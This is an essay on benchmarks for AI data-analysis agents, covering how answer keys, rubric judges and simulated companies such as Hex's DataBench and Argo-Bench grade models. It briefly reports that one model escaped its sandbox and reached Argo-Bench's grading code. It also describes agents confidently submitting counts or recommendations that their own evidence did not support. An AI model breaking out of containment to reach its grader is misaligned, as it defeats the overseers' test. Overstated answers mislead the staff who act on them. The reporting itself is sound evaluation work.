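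But the size of the effect depends on the questions. Removing the documentation did little harm in the tests by Ma and colleagues, where column names were readable and many questions stated the company's rule. Context matters most when the answer depends on a company decision that isn't recorded in its tables.

A benchmark can supply context along with the data, as Sequeda and colleagues did with their ontology and Cube did with its text file, so "always incomplete" is also too strong for some uses. Sikaria's experiment compared eight kinds of context quite precisely in a sandbox with a frozen warehouse and sealed answers. An ordinary benchmark can't compare how well rival products gather context for themselves. To do that, it would have to supply raw material, such as query logs, documents and staff messages, and let each product prepare before the questions arrive, which would remove the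 vendor's excuse in Stancil's example.

dbt Labs' *What data agent benchmarks do and don't tell us* adds a second gap. Most benchmarks treat it as cheating if an agent remembers its mistakes on one task and does better on the next, but a company would want exactly that. The article guesses that sandbox tests greatly underestimate agents that can also read a company's code, chats and documents. It offers no measurements, and Anthropic's experiment with thousands of SQL files is a reason for caution, since access to more material did not lead to better answers there.

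### Stancil's three proposals

Stancil suggests building a benchmark around one business and simulating as much of its context as possible, instead of spreading the tasks over many industries. He thinks this is probably infeasible, because somebody would have to invent things like recordings of phone calls. But the dbt Labs article describes a benchmark by Izzy Miller that simulates 90 days at a business, with tasks that build on one another.

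He thinks it is more realistic for a few companies to act as sponsors, each keeping its data private and regularly testing new agents on it. Outsiders would have to trust the results, which is hard if the sponsor sells its own agent. Many analytics products also run inside a particular database or take weeks to set up, so one company could hardly test many of them. ClickHouse's benchmark comes close to this model, since its questions came from staff, but its synthetic copy of the warehouse can't include everything an analyst there would know.

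The remaining proposal is for each company to test agents on its own data and share what it learns. Teams can replace ADE-bench's tasks with their own and run them on clones of their database and dbt project. This gives a company the most relevant answer because the test uses the context its agent will have. But the results are hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's 95% and Sikaria's 83% come from different questions, warehouses and graders, so we can't tell from them whose method is better.

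Private tests, like nearly all the experiments above, also have the weakness that the people who prepare the context know the questions. Holding back recent questions, as suggested for Sikaria's log, would fix this easily, since a company gets new ones every day.

### What Ramp and OpenAI say about their own agents

Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, launched an internal agent called Ramp Research in August 2025. Ramp (2025) reports that the agent struggled even after the team had indexed the descriptions in dbt, its dashboards and its warehouse. Much of the missing knowledge was known only to the analysts responsible for each area, so the team asked them to write it down. The agent reads these documents when it needs them.

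To check the agent, the team first notified the responsible analyst about every question, but this recreated the queue the agent was supposed to remove. The team then wrote tests for the most important concepts in each area. The tests check the final answer and the intermediate steps, such as which tables the agent used. If a test fails, the analysts can see whether the agent picked the wrong table or misused the right one, then update the documents and rerun the test.

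Ramp's results measure usage. In four weeks, the agent answered 1,476 questions in its own chat channel, compared with 66 answered in the older help channel. Staff evidently find the agent convenient, but they could find it convenient even if it made errors they didn't notice, so these figures can't show how many answers were right.

According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's internal agent draws on six layers of context: records of how people use each table, including past queries; descriptions by experts; an analysis of the code that produces the table; company documents and messages; saved corrections from earlier conversations; and live queries for anything the other layers don't cover. They regard the code as especially informative because it shows what a table leaves out, such as traffic that doesn't come from ChatGPT itself.

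In one example, the agent had to find how many logged-in people used ChatGPT's image generator each day. It finished in 1 minute 22 seconds with its saved corrections, but was still working after 22 minutes without them. Xu and colleagues continuously test the agent on questions with hand-written gold queries, using a grader model that looks at both the SQL and the result. They publish no accuracy figure, so the contribution of each layer is unknown.

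On 10 September 2026, OpenAI launched a version for customers, the Data agent in ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), the agent takes business terms and metric definitions from a customer's semantic layers, dashboards and code. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's sales and marketing organisation and nearly all of its product team use data agents in ChatGPT Work.

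OpenAI launched its data agent without a public accuracy benchmark. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips the one thing*, reports that OpenAI compared the agent's results with those of its internal tools to confirm that they matched, but gave no number. Arpan Shah, a general manager at OpenAI, told Kerner that the agent combines context from a customer's tools as it works and does not build a lasting context layer of its own.

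Its accuracy will therefore depend heavily on the definitions each customer already has, and Stancil's argument gives OpenAI a partial defence. A score on OpenAI's well-documented warehouse would be a poor guide to accuracy at a company where marketing and sales still disagree on what an account is. But customers could have compared scores with and without that documentation to see how much of the preparation they would have to do themselves.

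## How can an answer to a vague request be graded?

A company can define "account" and "revenue" precisely and still get requests that no definition settles, such as Stancil's question about which marketing campaign performed the best. Such questions have no single right answer, so most benchmarks leave them out. Designers who keep them have tried grading answers against lists of options, majority votes among models, and written instructions for a judge.

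### Multiple choice

ADE-bench turns some open questions into multiple choice. In one task, a user wants to know whether racing drivers have become faster or slower over the years. An analyst has calculated average lap times for each track and year, adjusted for pit stops. The agent must pick out the faults in this analysis from six options, and more than one may be right. The table lists the options and one way an agent could check each.

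| Option | Possible fault | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ignores changes to the track | Know that tracks get rebuilt, or look for sudden jumps in lap times |
| B | Treats unfinished laps incorrectly | Look for missing or extreme times in the data |
| C | Counts laps more than once when a driver made several pit stops | Read how the SQL joins laps to pit stops |
| D | Ignores caution flags, which make drivers slow down | Know the rules of racing |
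| E | Adjusts incorrectly for pit stops | Recalculate a few laps |
| F | Measures by race instead of by track | Check the grain of the table |

Option C would be true if the SQL joined every lap to every pit stop the driver made in that race. Imagine two drivers who complete the same number of laps. One averages 90 seconds and stops once, and the other averages 100 seconds and stops three times. The correct average is 95 seconds, but the join counts the slower driver's laps three times and gives (90 + 3 × 100) / 4 = 97.5.

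The agent writes its letters into a single-cell table, and ADE-bench compares that cell with the answer key, so no judge has to interpret prose. Guessing rarely works, because six options allow 64 combinations. The grading is also strict, since an agent that judged each option correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole set right only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time.

Stancil accepts that nobody will give a real agent such a list. He compares the question to the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, which gives schools useful information even though it doesn't resemble a lawyer's work. He thinks a question is valuable if stronger agents do better on it than weaker ones.

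He believes that they do, based on reading how agents reasoned through these problems, but he gives no figure. Someone could test this by having analysts grade several agents' free-form criticisms of the same analyses, then checking whether the agents rank in the same order on the multiple-choice version. Even a strong correlation would only justify ranking the agents. A data team would learn little from a multiple-choice score of 80% about how often it can trust an agent's unprompted criticism.

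With multiple choice, the agent also doesn't have to think of the fault itself. An agent that reads option D only has to decide whether caution flags slow the cars, whereas an analyst would first have to think of caution flags. Stancil saw in the agents' logs that models sometimes considered angles the designers had missed, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for a good objection that isn't on the list.

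### Agreement among models

The questions from ClickHouse's employees came without verified answers, so Brown had three models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each explore the warehouse and answer every question independently. If at least two reached the same result, Brown used it as the answer key, and if all three differed, he dropped the question.

The filter removed 39 of 243 questions, or 16%. Vague questions are more likely than clear ones to produce three different results, so it probably removed many of the questions that are hardest to grade.

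Checking whether three models agree can't catch every ambiguous question. If a question has only two readings and all three models write correct SQL, at least two of them must agree. Say an employee asks for "active customers" and means those who pay, but each model has an 80% chance of taking it to mean those who logged in. If the models choose independently, at least two of them will choose the login reading about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and the answer key will then mark the employee's meaning as wrong. Real models may do worse, since Sullutrone and colleagues found that models tend to guess the same reading of an ambiguous question.

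Brown acknowledges that "agreement is not verification", because models from different companies share training data and habits of reasoning. Nobody knows how often the three agreed on a wrong answer. Brown hopes to have people audit the answers eventually, and even a small audit would give a rough error rate. If analysts checked 50 of the answer keys and found five mistakes, the estimate would be about 10%, with a standard error of about four points.

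All three models agreed on 51.7% of the answer keys, or about 104 of the final 201 questions. The other 97 were decided by two votes to one. Many of these splits may be cases in which two strong models were right and a weaker one was wrong, since Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in the bottom third when Brown tested 28 models on the same questions. However, Brown doesn't report which model dissented. GPT-5.5 was also tested, so it and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both graded against keys they had helped to write.

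The next step is to compare a contestant's answer with the key. Two correct tables can use different names for the same column, such as `total_dollar_usage` and `monthly_spend`. Brown added a step that links such columns, and 84.9% of the matching results matched only because of it. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then judge the answer by majority vote, using the outcome of this comparison and the contestant's written conclusion.

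Brown also checked whether jurors favour their own company's models. OpenAI's juror was the most generous and Google's the harshest. After adjusting for this, the three jurors favoured their own families by 0.9, 0 and 1.2 points, which is too little to change many majority votes. However, the description of the jury is inconsistent. Brown writes that the panel excludes the family of the model being graded, but a bias audit of this kind requires jurors to grade models from their own family, and a caption excludes only the model itself.

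### Rubrics that allow several good answers

Checking whether two models agree works for questions with a specific result, such as a table or a number. Requests for advice rarely have one, so designers write a rubric that describes what a good answer contains, and an LLM judge applies it.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tests models on business cases that come with instructors' solutions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each rubric item 0 or 1, and its prompt includes a warning that some questions have no objectively correct answer. Answers can earn partial credit, but the rubric items come from the instructor's solution, so a well-argued answer that reaches a different conclusion could still lose points.

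*DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, handles this problem better. Experts list the different approaches to each part of a question, and the judge applies only the criteria for the approach closest to the agent's. For the campaign question, one approach might rank campaigns by profit and another by new customers. An agent that ranked them by profit would have to calculate profit correctly, but it wouldn't lose marks for ignoring new customers. An approach that none of the experts thought of still has no criteria of its own.

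For depth, readability and charts, the judge compares the agent's report with five prepared reports and counts how often it is better (G), about the same (S) or worse (B):

score = max(0, G − B) / (G + S + B)

A report that beats three of the five prepared reports, equals one and loses to one scores (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4. A report that beats two and loses to three scores zero, the same as one that loses to all five. The score therefore depends heavily on how good the prepared reports are.

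### Hex's DataBench

DataBench, which Hex published in August 2026, applies rubric grading to the kind of request that employees send to a data agent. All 100 tasks are set at Shorelane Commerce, the fictional office-supplies company in the order-volume example. Shorelane has sales of about $129 million a year from online orders, business subscriptions and a marketplace where it takes a cut of other sellers' sales. Its six years of records are messy. A platform change in 2021 lost some customer IDs, and every customer now has between two and four IDs. Three generations of subscription plan are still in use.

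The agent also gets written guides and a semantic layer. The layer's definitions are reliable, but some tasks need data it doesn't cover, so the agent has to work with raw tables.

Some tasks are direct questions, such as what the conversion rate is by device and browser. The others are open-ended and call for a decision or a piece of work. In one, an advertising agency wants Shorelane to spend 30% more, citing return on ad spend (the revenue credited to adverts, divided by their cost). The user asks whether to approve this and, if not, how to divide the money better.

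Shorelane's three ad platforms report different totals for the sales they produced, and such figures can mislead. For example, a customer might click adverts on two platforms, each of which cost $100, and then place a $400 order. Both platforms claim the order and report a return of 4, but the company spent $200 to get $400, a return of 2. A rubric can require the agent to notice a problem like this without specifying one correct budget in advance.

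Hex writes each rubric in ordinary prose, as a brief for a grader. The brief gives the right answer and the evidence for it, explains why the task is difficult, and describes the traps and common ways of failing. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the agent's conversation, anything the agent produced and, where relevant, a table of expected results, and is told to use its own judgement within the brief. Hex runs the judge three times on every attempt and takes a vote. The runs agreed 96% of the time.

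Hex's *We had to build new evals for Fable* describes what an answer needed to pass one task from an earlier test set, also based at Shorelane. A user has a packet of figures for the board that the data team calls technically correct, but suspects the packet will lead to the wrong decision. The agent has to find what is wrong and advise the user.

The planted problem is that, from August to October 2025, the cost of goods in the orders table is about 1.4 times the sum of the costs of the items in those orders. For an order that sold for $150 and whose items cost $100, the items table implies a profit of $50, while the orders table shows a cost of $140 and a profit of $10. To pass, an agent has to consider several explanations, find this discrepancy, and treat the record revenue as a symptom. It must also advise against repeating the peak-season strategy until someone establishes whether the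 extra cost is a real surcharge or a data error.

This rubric rewards the work of a good analyst, but it also shows a weakness of rubrics. An agent might find a different real problem in the packet, give sensible advice about it and still fail, because the rubric's author had the cost discrepancy in mind. A person reading the reply is more likely to notice this than a judge told to look for that discrepancy.

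### Scores by type of task

Hex ran 32 combinations of model and effort level, a setting that controls how much a model reasons and explores before it answers. Every combination scored at least 50%. Models passed 75% of the direct questions and 66% of the open-ended tasks. Ten tasks from across the benchmark contain what Hex calls traps, where an easy and plausible answer is wrong and the agent has to dig further. Models passed 54% of those.

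The messy warehouse caused fewer failures than Hex expected. In one task, a renamed mobile channel makes mobile orders seem to collapse, and 31 of the 32 runs found the cause and corrected the trend. China's Kimi K2.7 did so in 82 seconds for 15 cents. In another task, the agent must find the value of the sales pipeline as of 15 January. Because deals have changed stage since then, it has to replay every change up to that date, and 29 of the 32 combinations got it right.

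In both tasks the user's aim is clear, and the data contains the evidence that something is wrong. A model can read a large set of query results at once, which makes it easy to spot a trend that ends in the same month another begins. Hex concludes that messy data is manageable when a task's intent and limits are clear.

Hex intended five of its tasks to be impossible and expected models to say so, but Claude Fable 5 kept finding correct ways to answer them, and Hex had to change the tasks. If nobody had read those replies, a judge that followed the answer key would have marked correct answers as failures. The wrong gold queries in BIRD are the same kind of fault, but Hex caught the errors in its own key.

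Part of the nine-point gap between direct and open-ended tasks may come from the grading. Hex fails a reply that gets 90 of 100 things right but draws the wrong conclusion or presents a number misleadingly. An open-ended reply contains more claims, so it has more chances to fail. Hex reasonably argues that nobody wants an analyst with correct figures and bad advice. But under this rule, the 66% score doesn't mean that a third of the work was wrong.

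### The collections list

One trap is a request for a list of customers to call about unpaid bills, on a day when two billing systems disagree about who is behind. The obvious answer, to call everyone the systems disagree about, is wrong because a separate ledger of cash received shows that most of these customers have already paid. The overdue flags are out of date, left over from copying data between systems. There is still good evidence for the obvious answer, including genuine payment reminders and documented rules about which system is responsible for which data.

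Only Claude Opus 5 passed. Fable 5, at maximum effort, gave the wrong answer and set out all the evidence for it. Staff acting on that answer would have phoned customers who owed nothing.

A multiple-choice version of this task would need an option such as "the overdue flags may be out of date", which would tell the agent where to look. Using a vote among models to set the answer key would probably have been worse. If two models other than Opus 5 had produced the same wrong list, that list would have become the answer key and Opus 5 would have failed. Hex's rubric is correct because Hex planted the stale flags and knows what the ledger contains.

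### The split shipments

Another trap asks whether orders that ship in several boxes lead to more support tickets. These invented figures show the sort of pattern that an agent would find:

| Boxes per order | Orders | Tickets | Tickets per order | Tickets per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Every parcel seems to carry the same 10% risk of a complaint. Opus 5, at maximum effort, spent eleven minutes on correct arithmetic of this kind and concluded that each extra parcel gives the customer another reason to complain. It reported that it had verified the mechanism and made a confident recommendation.

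But the warehouse splits orders when stock is scattered or running short, and those conditions cause delays and complaints of their own. The table would therefore show more tickets for orders with more boxes even if the extra boxes caused no complaints. If the boxes do cause the complaints, the company should pack orders together, but if shortages cause them, holding an order until everything fits in one box would make customers wait even longer. The data can't show which explanation is right, so a good answer has to report only the correlation or suggest a way to test the cause.

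Similar overconfidence appeared on tasks with no answer. A user asked whether a Midwest campaign had been worth the money, and an agent replied confidently that it hadn't, although the data needed to judge it didn't exist. On another task, Fable 5 noted correctly that nothing linked the customers of an acquired company to Shorelane's own register, then recommended merging a hundred of them anyway.

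Miller, who built Hex's test environment, argues in *Welcome to Our Data Benchmark* that more capable models fall into the same traps as weaker ones because they accept the first answer and don't ask clarifying questions. DataBench supports this only in part. Nearly every model failed the collections task. But the smallest models came close to the best on direct questions and fell far behind on the traps, so capability helps avoid them.

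The 54% is also an average over only ten tasks. If it covers all 32 combinations equally, the other nine tasks would average about 59%, so the collections task alone lowers the score by about five points. None of these scores covers a follow-up. Hex found that models are very good at fixing such mistakes once a person questions them, so a manager who challenges a surprising answer should do better than the scores suggest.

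### When more effort lowers the score

On programming benchmarks, models usually do better, or at least no worse, when they have more time to reason. On DataBench, Opus 5 had the best score of any model at the high setting and did much worse at the two settings above it.

One task concerns a customer who paid $92,000 for a year and cancelled four days later. At medium effort, Opus 5 gave the correct answer, that access continues until the end of the paid year. At maximum effort, it did three times the work and showed that the billing system had not cut short a paid period in any of 916 cancellations, but it still offered the cancellation date as a possible end of access.

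Hex first suspected its own rubrics, so staff audited and graded every run again by hand, but the effect remained. The explanation is that a programmer can use extra effort to run tests, which show when the work is finished, whereas an analyst's extra queries turn up more possible readings without showing which are wrong. A model that keeps looking can therefore abandon a simple correct answer.

Some of the drop depends on how the rubric scores doubt, because Hex heavily penalises confusing answers. Opus 5 was too hesitant about the cancelled subscription and too sure about the split shipments, both at maximum effort. A grader has to decide for each task how much certainty the evidence supports, and a different grader might have forgiven the unnecessary caveat. With only 100 tasks, small dips between effort levels could also be due to chance.

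Hex says Fable 5 was the only model that consistently gained from more effort, and that it scored 85 out of 100. In June, however, Hex had found that Fable 5 did slightly worse at maximum effort on some of Hex's easier test sets, but better on the hardest. Whether extra effort helps may therefore depend on the task as much as on the model. A company could save money by reserving the highest setting for long, open-ended work.

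### Can one model judge the others?

The 96% agreement between judge runs measures consistency. If GPT-5.6 Sol misreads a rubric the same way each time, all three runs will agree on a wrong verdict.

Hex has seen its judges make this kind of mistake. In an earlier test, the right answer was 2.04% and a flawed method gave 2.03%, and the judge accepted the wrong figure 35% of the time. If each run had an independent 35% chance of accepting it, a majority vote of three runs would still accept it 3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³ = 28% of the time. If each run had only a 5% chance, the vote would cut that to 0.7%. Voting therefore removes occasional slips but does little about mistakes the judge makes often. Hex also reported that its judges tended to be too harsh, which would lower every score.

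GPT-5.6 Sol grades its own answers as well as those of Anthropic's models. Favouritism can't explain why Anthropic's Opus 5 came top, but it might have raised the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model that nearly matched Sol at about a fourteenth of the cost. Brown's audit suggests that any such bias would be small. But Brown's jurors knew whether the numbers in an answer matched the key, while the judge of an open-ended recommendation has more room to prefer a familiar style.

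Other groups use safeguards that DataBench lacks. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (2026) uses judges from three companies and takes the median of their scores, so one biased judge can't decide the result. In *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (2026), three subject experts scored 100 randomly chosen answers with the same rubric as the LLM judge. Hex staff checked many runs by reading them, but Hex doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people, which would be more useful than the 96%.

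### Private tasks and newer models

Hex keeps the tasks private so that nobody can train a model on them. It plans to release the Shorelane environment but not the questions. This avoids the memorisation that Brown found with Spider, but outsiders can't audit the rubrics as they audited BIRD's public answer keys.

The test has continued with newer models. In October 2026, Hex's *Research Blog* reported that Muse Wonder, from Meta, was the first model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic to score alongside those companies' recent models. On ClickHouse's test, by contrast, openly available models took five of the top ten places in September, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came second, two points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The most likely reason for the difference is that ClickHouse's questions have results that can be checked. Smaller models also came close to the leaders on DataBench's direct questions. But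 Hex and ClickHouse use different harnesses and graders, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Hex has a commercial interest in the results. It sells a data agent, and McCardel (2026), in *A new era for Hex, and data*, says it has over 2,500 customers and has raised another $100 million. DataBench runs on a Hex feature for testing agents, which *Introducing Evals* (2026) announced nine days before the benchmark. Every model ran inside Hex's product, so the benchmark can't favour Hex over a competing agent, but it does favour the message that analytics is hard and needs a specialised tool. Hex also chose the tasks and wrote the rubrics.

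Rival companies also publish benchmarks. Kerner reports that Databricks released one in September 2026. Basedash, which sells an AI data analyst, graded eleven tools by the share of fixed criteria their replies met. It ranked itself first, with 95.8%, and Hex fourth, with 80.6%. Fixed criteria leave the judge less discretion than Hex's briefs do, but Basedash still chose the questions.

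## Can a simulated company supply the right answers?

Hex could write a correct rubric for the collections list because its own staff had planted the out-of-date flags. A few research groups have extended this idea to a whole business. They write a program that simulates customers, staff and suppliers over many months and keeps a full record of what happened (the latent state). The program then fills a data warehouse with only what a real company's systems would have stored. The agent works with the warehouse, and the grader checks its answers against the full record.

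If the program makes one courier steal twelve orders, the thefts appear in the warehouse as twelve refunds among thousands with innocent causes, but the grader has a list with the thief's name on it. A real delivery company has no such list, because nobody records undetected thefts. It also cannot find out what would have happened if it had made a different decision, whereas a simulator can calculate that. Simulation also avoids a major cause of wrong gold queries, since nobody has to work out the answer key from the warehouse.

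### Argo-Bench's delivery company

Argo-Bench, which Tomitsuka and colleagues released in October 2026, simulates a food-delivery platform in New York City during 2024. Real platforms keep their order records private, but the city makes them report totals for orders, fees, courier pay and hours, and publishes the totals every quarter.

The researchers combined 34 public datasets and reports. Some supply real things, such as the city's 45,834 restaurants and 1.07 million home addresses. Others supply only a pattern, such as how long drivers' shifts typically last in Chicago taxi records. The researchers adjusted the simulation until it came close to the city's totals. The simulated company has 3.4 million active customers and 81 million orders, about 55% of the deliveries that apps reported to the city that year. Its income and costs per delivery are within 5% of the city's figures in 13 of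 16 quarterly comparisons. Courier pay is 6% to 9% too high after April, when the legal minimum rose from $17.96 to $19.56 an hour.

The simulation also includes kinds of fraud that real platforms have reported. Some couriers steal orders or fake their location, and some restaurants and customers collude on refunds.

The simulator exports this world in the format of Oracle E-Business Suite, software that large companies use for orders, payments and accounts. The warehouse has 235 tables and 7.49 billion rows. Each order creates consistent records in the tables for dispatch, courier pay, restaurant payments and the company's ledger. Three consultants with 14 to 31 years of experience in such systems helped design the warehouse.

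The researchers published the warehouse of one simulated world and ran their tests on another with different customers, couriers and answers, so an agent can't score well by memorising the public version. During development, one model got out of its sandbox and reached the grading code, so the researchers discarded those runs and isolated the agents properly.

### Grading a decision by what it costs

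Agents in Argo-Bench use a Python library to file actions, such as banning accounts, freezing a restaurant's payments, dividing a budget or publishing the table behind a dashboard, instead of returning a query. Of the 210 tasks, 178 require such an action or a forecast, and most of the rest require the agent to report a figure. In 99 tasks the agent sees only the warehouse data up to a certain month, as an analyst working at that time would have.

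One task concerns couriers who split refunds with their regular customers. The customer claims that the food never arrived, the platform refunds the order, and the courier keeps the pay. The simulator planted 243 such couriers, along with 729 honest ones who have a regular customer in a building with a parcel thief. A ban costs $2 to review. Banning an honest courier also loses the profit the platform makes from that courier, typically $384, and missing a guilty one costs about $140 in refunds. The score is

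100 × (1 − cost of the agent's decisions ÷ cost of the cheaper of banning nobody and banning everybody).

Banning nobody would cost $34,077. An agent that bans 200 guilty couriers and 30 honest ones pays $460 for reviews (230 × $2), $6,020 for the guilty couriers it missed (43 × $140) and $11,520 for the honest ones it banned (30 × $384). The total is $18,000, which scores about 47. The 30 wrong bans cost nearly twice as much as the 43 misses, whereas a plain count of correct names would treat the two kinds of mistake much more alike. The same calculation applies to the customers involved, who make up a third of the task's score. At their best, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 99, and GPT-6 Astra scored 49. No other model scored above 28.

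### Forecasting May's top-ups

The city's minimum pay covers all the time a courier is connected to the app, including time without a delivery. If a courier's pay for the week is below the minimum, the platform pays the difference, called a true-up. One task is to forecast total true-ups for May 2024 using data up to 30 April.

The relevant line in the accounts was about −$146,000 in both January and February and −$174,000 in March. It was negative because it also includes a small deduction for each connected hour. In April it jumped to $1,443,893. On 1 April, the day the higher minimum took effect, the platform also began restricting when couriers can connect, and it has tightened the limits since. The agent is told to expect 2.31 million connected hours in May. It must submit a central estimate and a range that should contain the true value with 80% probability.

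At $19.56 an hour, the minimum for those hours is about $45.2 million. If couriers earn more than this from deliveries, the platform has almost nothing to top up. A reference solution, which uses only six of the 235 tables, works out this top-up rule from April's weekly records. It estimates May's pay from April's normal weeks, because pay depends on the number of deliveries, not on how long couriers wait. It then compares this estimate with the minimum for the planned hours.

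The grader first transforms every figure v by

g(v) = asinh((v − r) / s),

where r is April's figure and s is about $934,000, a typical change from one month to the next. The asinh function is nearly a straight line close to zero and flattens out further away, so a wildly wrong forecast doesn't swamp the others. With m for the central figure, l and u for the ends of the range, y for the truth and d for the distance by which the truth falls outside the range, all on this scale, the error is

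WIS = (0.5 × |y − m| + 0.1 × (u − l) + d) / 1.5

and the score is 100 × (1 − WIS / 0.623). WIS stands for weighted interval score. The constant 0.623 is the median error of the benchmark's own reference forecasts, so a forecast as bad as a typical one of these scores zero. The lowest possible score is −200.

The true total for May was $33,266, or −1.200 on the transformed scale.

| Forecast | Central figure | 80% range | Same figures on the transformed scale | WIS | Score |
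|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat April | $1,443,893 | $246,300 to $2,641,486 | 0 (−1.067 to 1.067) | 0.631 | −1 |
| Reference solution | −$92,494 | −$92,494 to $211,349 | −1.272 (−1.272 to −1.090) | 0.036 | 94 |

A forecast that repeats April's figure misses by $1.41 million, and even its very wide range excludes the actual value. The reference solution's central figure is still about $126,000 too low, but that error is small compared with April's jump. Opus 5.5's best score on this task was 72, and GPT-6 Sol's was 5. The other twelve models' best scores were all below zero.

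### Scores across the 210 tasks

Tomitsuka and colleagues tested 14 models in September 2026 and counted a task as solved if it scored at least 95. The table gives results for six of them, each at its highest effort setting.

| Model | Average score | Solved | Finance | Fraud | Forecasts | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 34.8% | 90.0 | 66.1 | 35.3 | $4.71 |
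| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51.8 | 28.6% | 75.6 | 62.5 | 34.6 | $3.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.8 | 27.6% | 85.8 | 48.0 | 39.5 | $2.71 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.5 | 24.8% | 87.1 | 47.6 | 38.4 | $0.49 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.4 | 14.3% | 73.3 | 33.6 | 15.8 | $4.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.4 | 17.6% | 56.9 | 30.8 | 4.6 | $0.42 |

Opus 5.5 scored 8 to 10 points above the next three models. That lead is probably real, but the three are too close to one another to rank. Each model attempted each task only once at each effort level, so the scores can't be used to judge how consistent the models are. Claude Fable 5.1, which led ClickHouse's benchmark, was not tested, so a model available at the time might have scored higher than 59.5.

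Database queries can cost more than the model itself. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model tested, cost $0.06 per task in model use and $0.65 in database charges. Weaker models also tended to waste more of the money spent on queries. More than half of Kimi K3's query costs came from tasks on which it scored below 5.

Extra effort helped more clearly on Argo-Bench than on DataBench, where Opus 5 did worse at its top settings. On Argo-Bench, Opus 5.5 averaged 32.6 at low effort and improved with each increase in effort, reaching 59.5. An agent that keeps looking in Argo-Bench can often find a second record to check its answer against, which may explain the difference. This is only a guess, because the models and the grading also differ.

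### Wrong record, wrong objective, wrong quantity

Many of the failed runs used sound methods. Tomitsuka and colleagues trace these failures to reading the wrong record, pursuing the wrong objective or measuring the wrong quantity.

A marketing dashboard must show whether discount offers paid off, separately for members and non-members, so the agent has to establish who was a member when each message went out. When a member's card fails, the benefits continue for seven days, but the company doesn't cancel the contract until about three weeks after the failure. A customer whose card fails on 1 May loses the benefits around 8 May but still seems to have a live contract on 20 May, so an agent that relies on the contract record would wrongly count them as a member.

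Only three of the 47 combinations of model and effort level produced the right table, and 24 took membership from the contract dates. GPT-6.1 Sol also started with the contract dates, but then compared its list of members with the orders on which the company had applied a member benefit. It found 1,057 orders by supposed members with no benefit applied, started again from the billing history, and got the table right. At high effort, Sonnet 5.5 found the same kind of mismatch but missed the seven-day rule. It tried ending the benefits as soon as the card failed, which conflicted with 976 orders, and ending them at cancellation, which conflicted with 1,247. It submitted a table based on the cancellation rule, even though that rule conflicted with more orders.

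Dashboard tables score either 100 or zero, which makes this mistake look worse than it was. Using contract dates added about 0.9% to the number of messages sent to members. A marketing manager would have drawn the same conclusion in nearly every case, but in one of the 31 comparisons for members, the offer's result was reversed.

**Wrong objective.** Another group of tasks asks where to cut $9.6 million from the $24 million that the platform pays in courier bonuses, called quests. The platform uses quests to reduce its spending on surge pay, the higher rates it offers when couriers are scarce. GPT-6 Astra built a careful statistical model from the areas and hours in which the company had randomly withheld quests, then cut where quests bought the fewest hours of courier time. Its plan would have lost $86,281, while cutting every bonus by the same share would have saved $402,037.

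Opus 5.5 had the same prompt and found that quests replace surge pay. It cut quests where they saved the least surge pay per dollar, and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. The score is the agent's improvement over the uniform cut divided by the best plan's improvement over it, which is (3.090 − 0.402) / (3.116 − 0.402), or 99%.

When the prompt explained what quests are for and mentioned that the company had withheld some at random, the average score over all 47 settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. The prompt added both facts at once, so we can't tell how much each one helped. But most managers who request such a cut would know why the company pays the bonuses, and would tell the agent if it asked. Agents in Argo-Bench have nobody to ask, so part of the low score is due to missing information that they could have got from a short conversation.

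One task asks how many location reports the couriers' app sends each month. An idle courier's phone sends one every half hour, but the warehouse keeps only those sent on the hour. In 29 of 47 runs, the agent gave the number of stored rows for January, 13,575,751, instead of the number sent, 14,541,453. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap and wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. Only Sonnet 5.5, at its highest effort, added the missing reports.

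### When the company's own labels are wrong

The hidden record is especially useful for fraud. In one task the agent reviews 308 couriers the platform's risk software warned but never removed, and must remove the ones who steal. A longer version of the prompt includes a suggestion to learn from how the software treated couriers it had warned earlier in the year.

GPT-6 Astra followed the suggestion. It trained several models to predict which earlier couriers the software had removed or the company had confirmed as thieves. Its best model ranked a thief above a supposedly honest courier 93% of the time when tested on later cases. But 254 of the 456 earlier couriers the software never removed were stealing, and the model had learned to treat them as honest. Astra removed one honest courier and caught none of the 78 thieves it should have found. A real company would have seen the 93% score but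 not these errors.

With a shorter prompt that didn't mention the earlier cases, Astra checked whether deliveries had ended at the customer's building. It caught 40 of the 78 and removed no innocent couriers. The average over all settings rose from 8.8 to 32.0. The two prompts differ in other ways, but the result is a warning to companies that plan to teach an agent from their past decisions.

### Forecasts that are too sure of themselves

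An 80% range should contain the true value 80% of the time. Across 4,553 forecasts, the agents' ranges did so 44.8% of the time, so a finance team relying on them would have seen results outside the range more than half the time.

Some of these forecasts were hard because the warehouse covers only one year, so an agent couldn't learn from it that orders rise in December. But outside December, simply repeating the last known value worked better than the models' forecasts. Its ranges contained the true value in 21 of 32 cases (66%), compared with 44.7% for the models' ranges. The scoring did not encourage inaccurate ranges, since for 96.7% of the forecasts an agent would have maximized its expected score by reporting its honest range.

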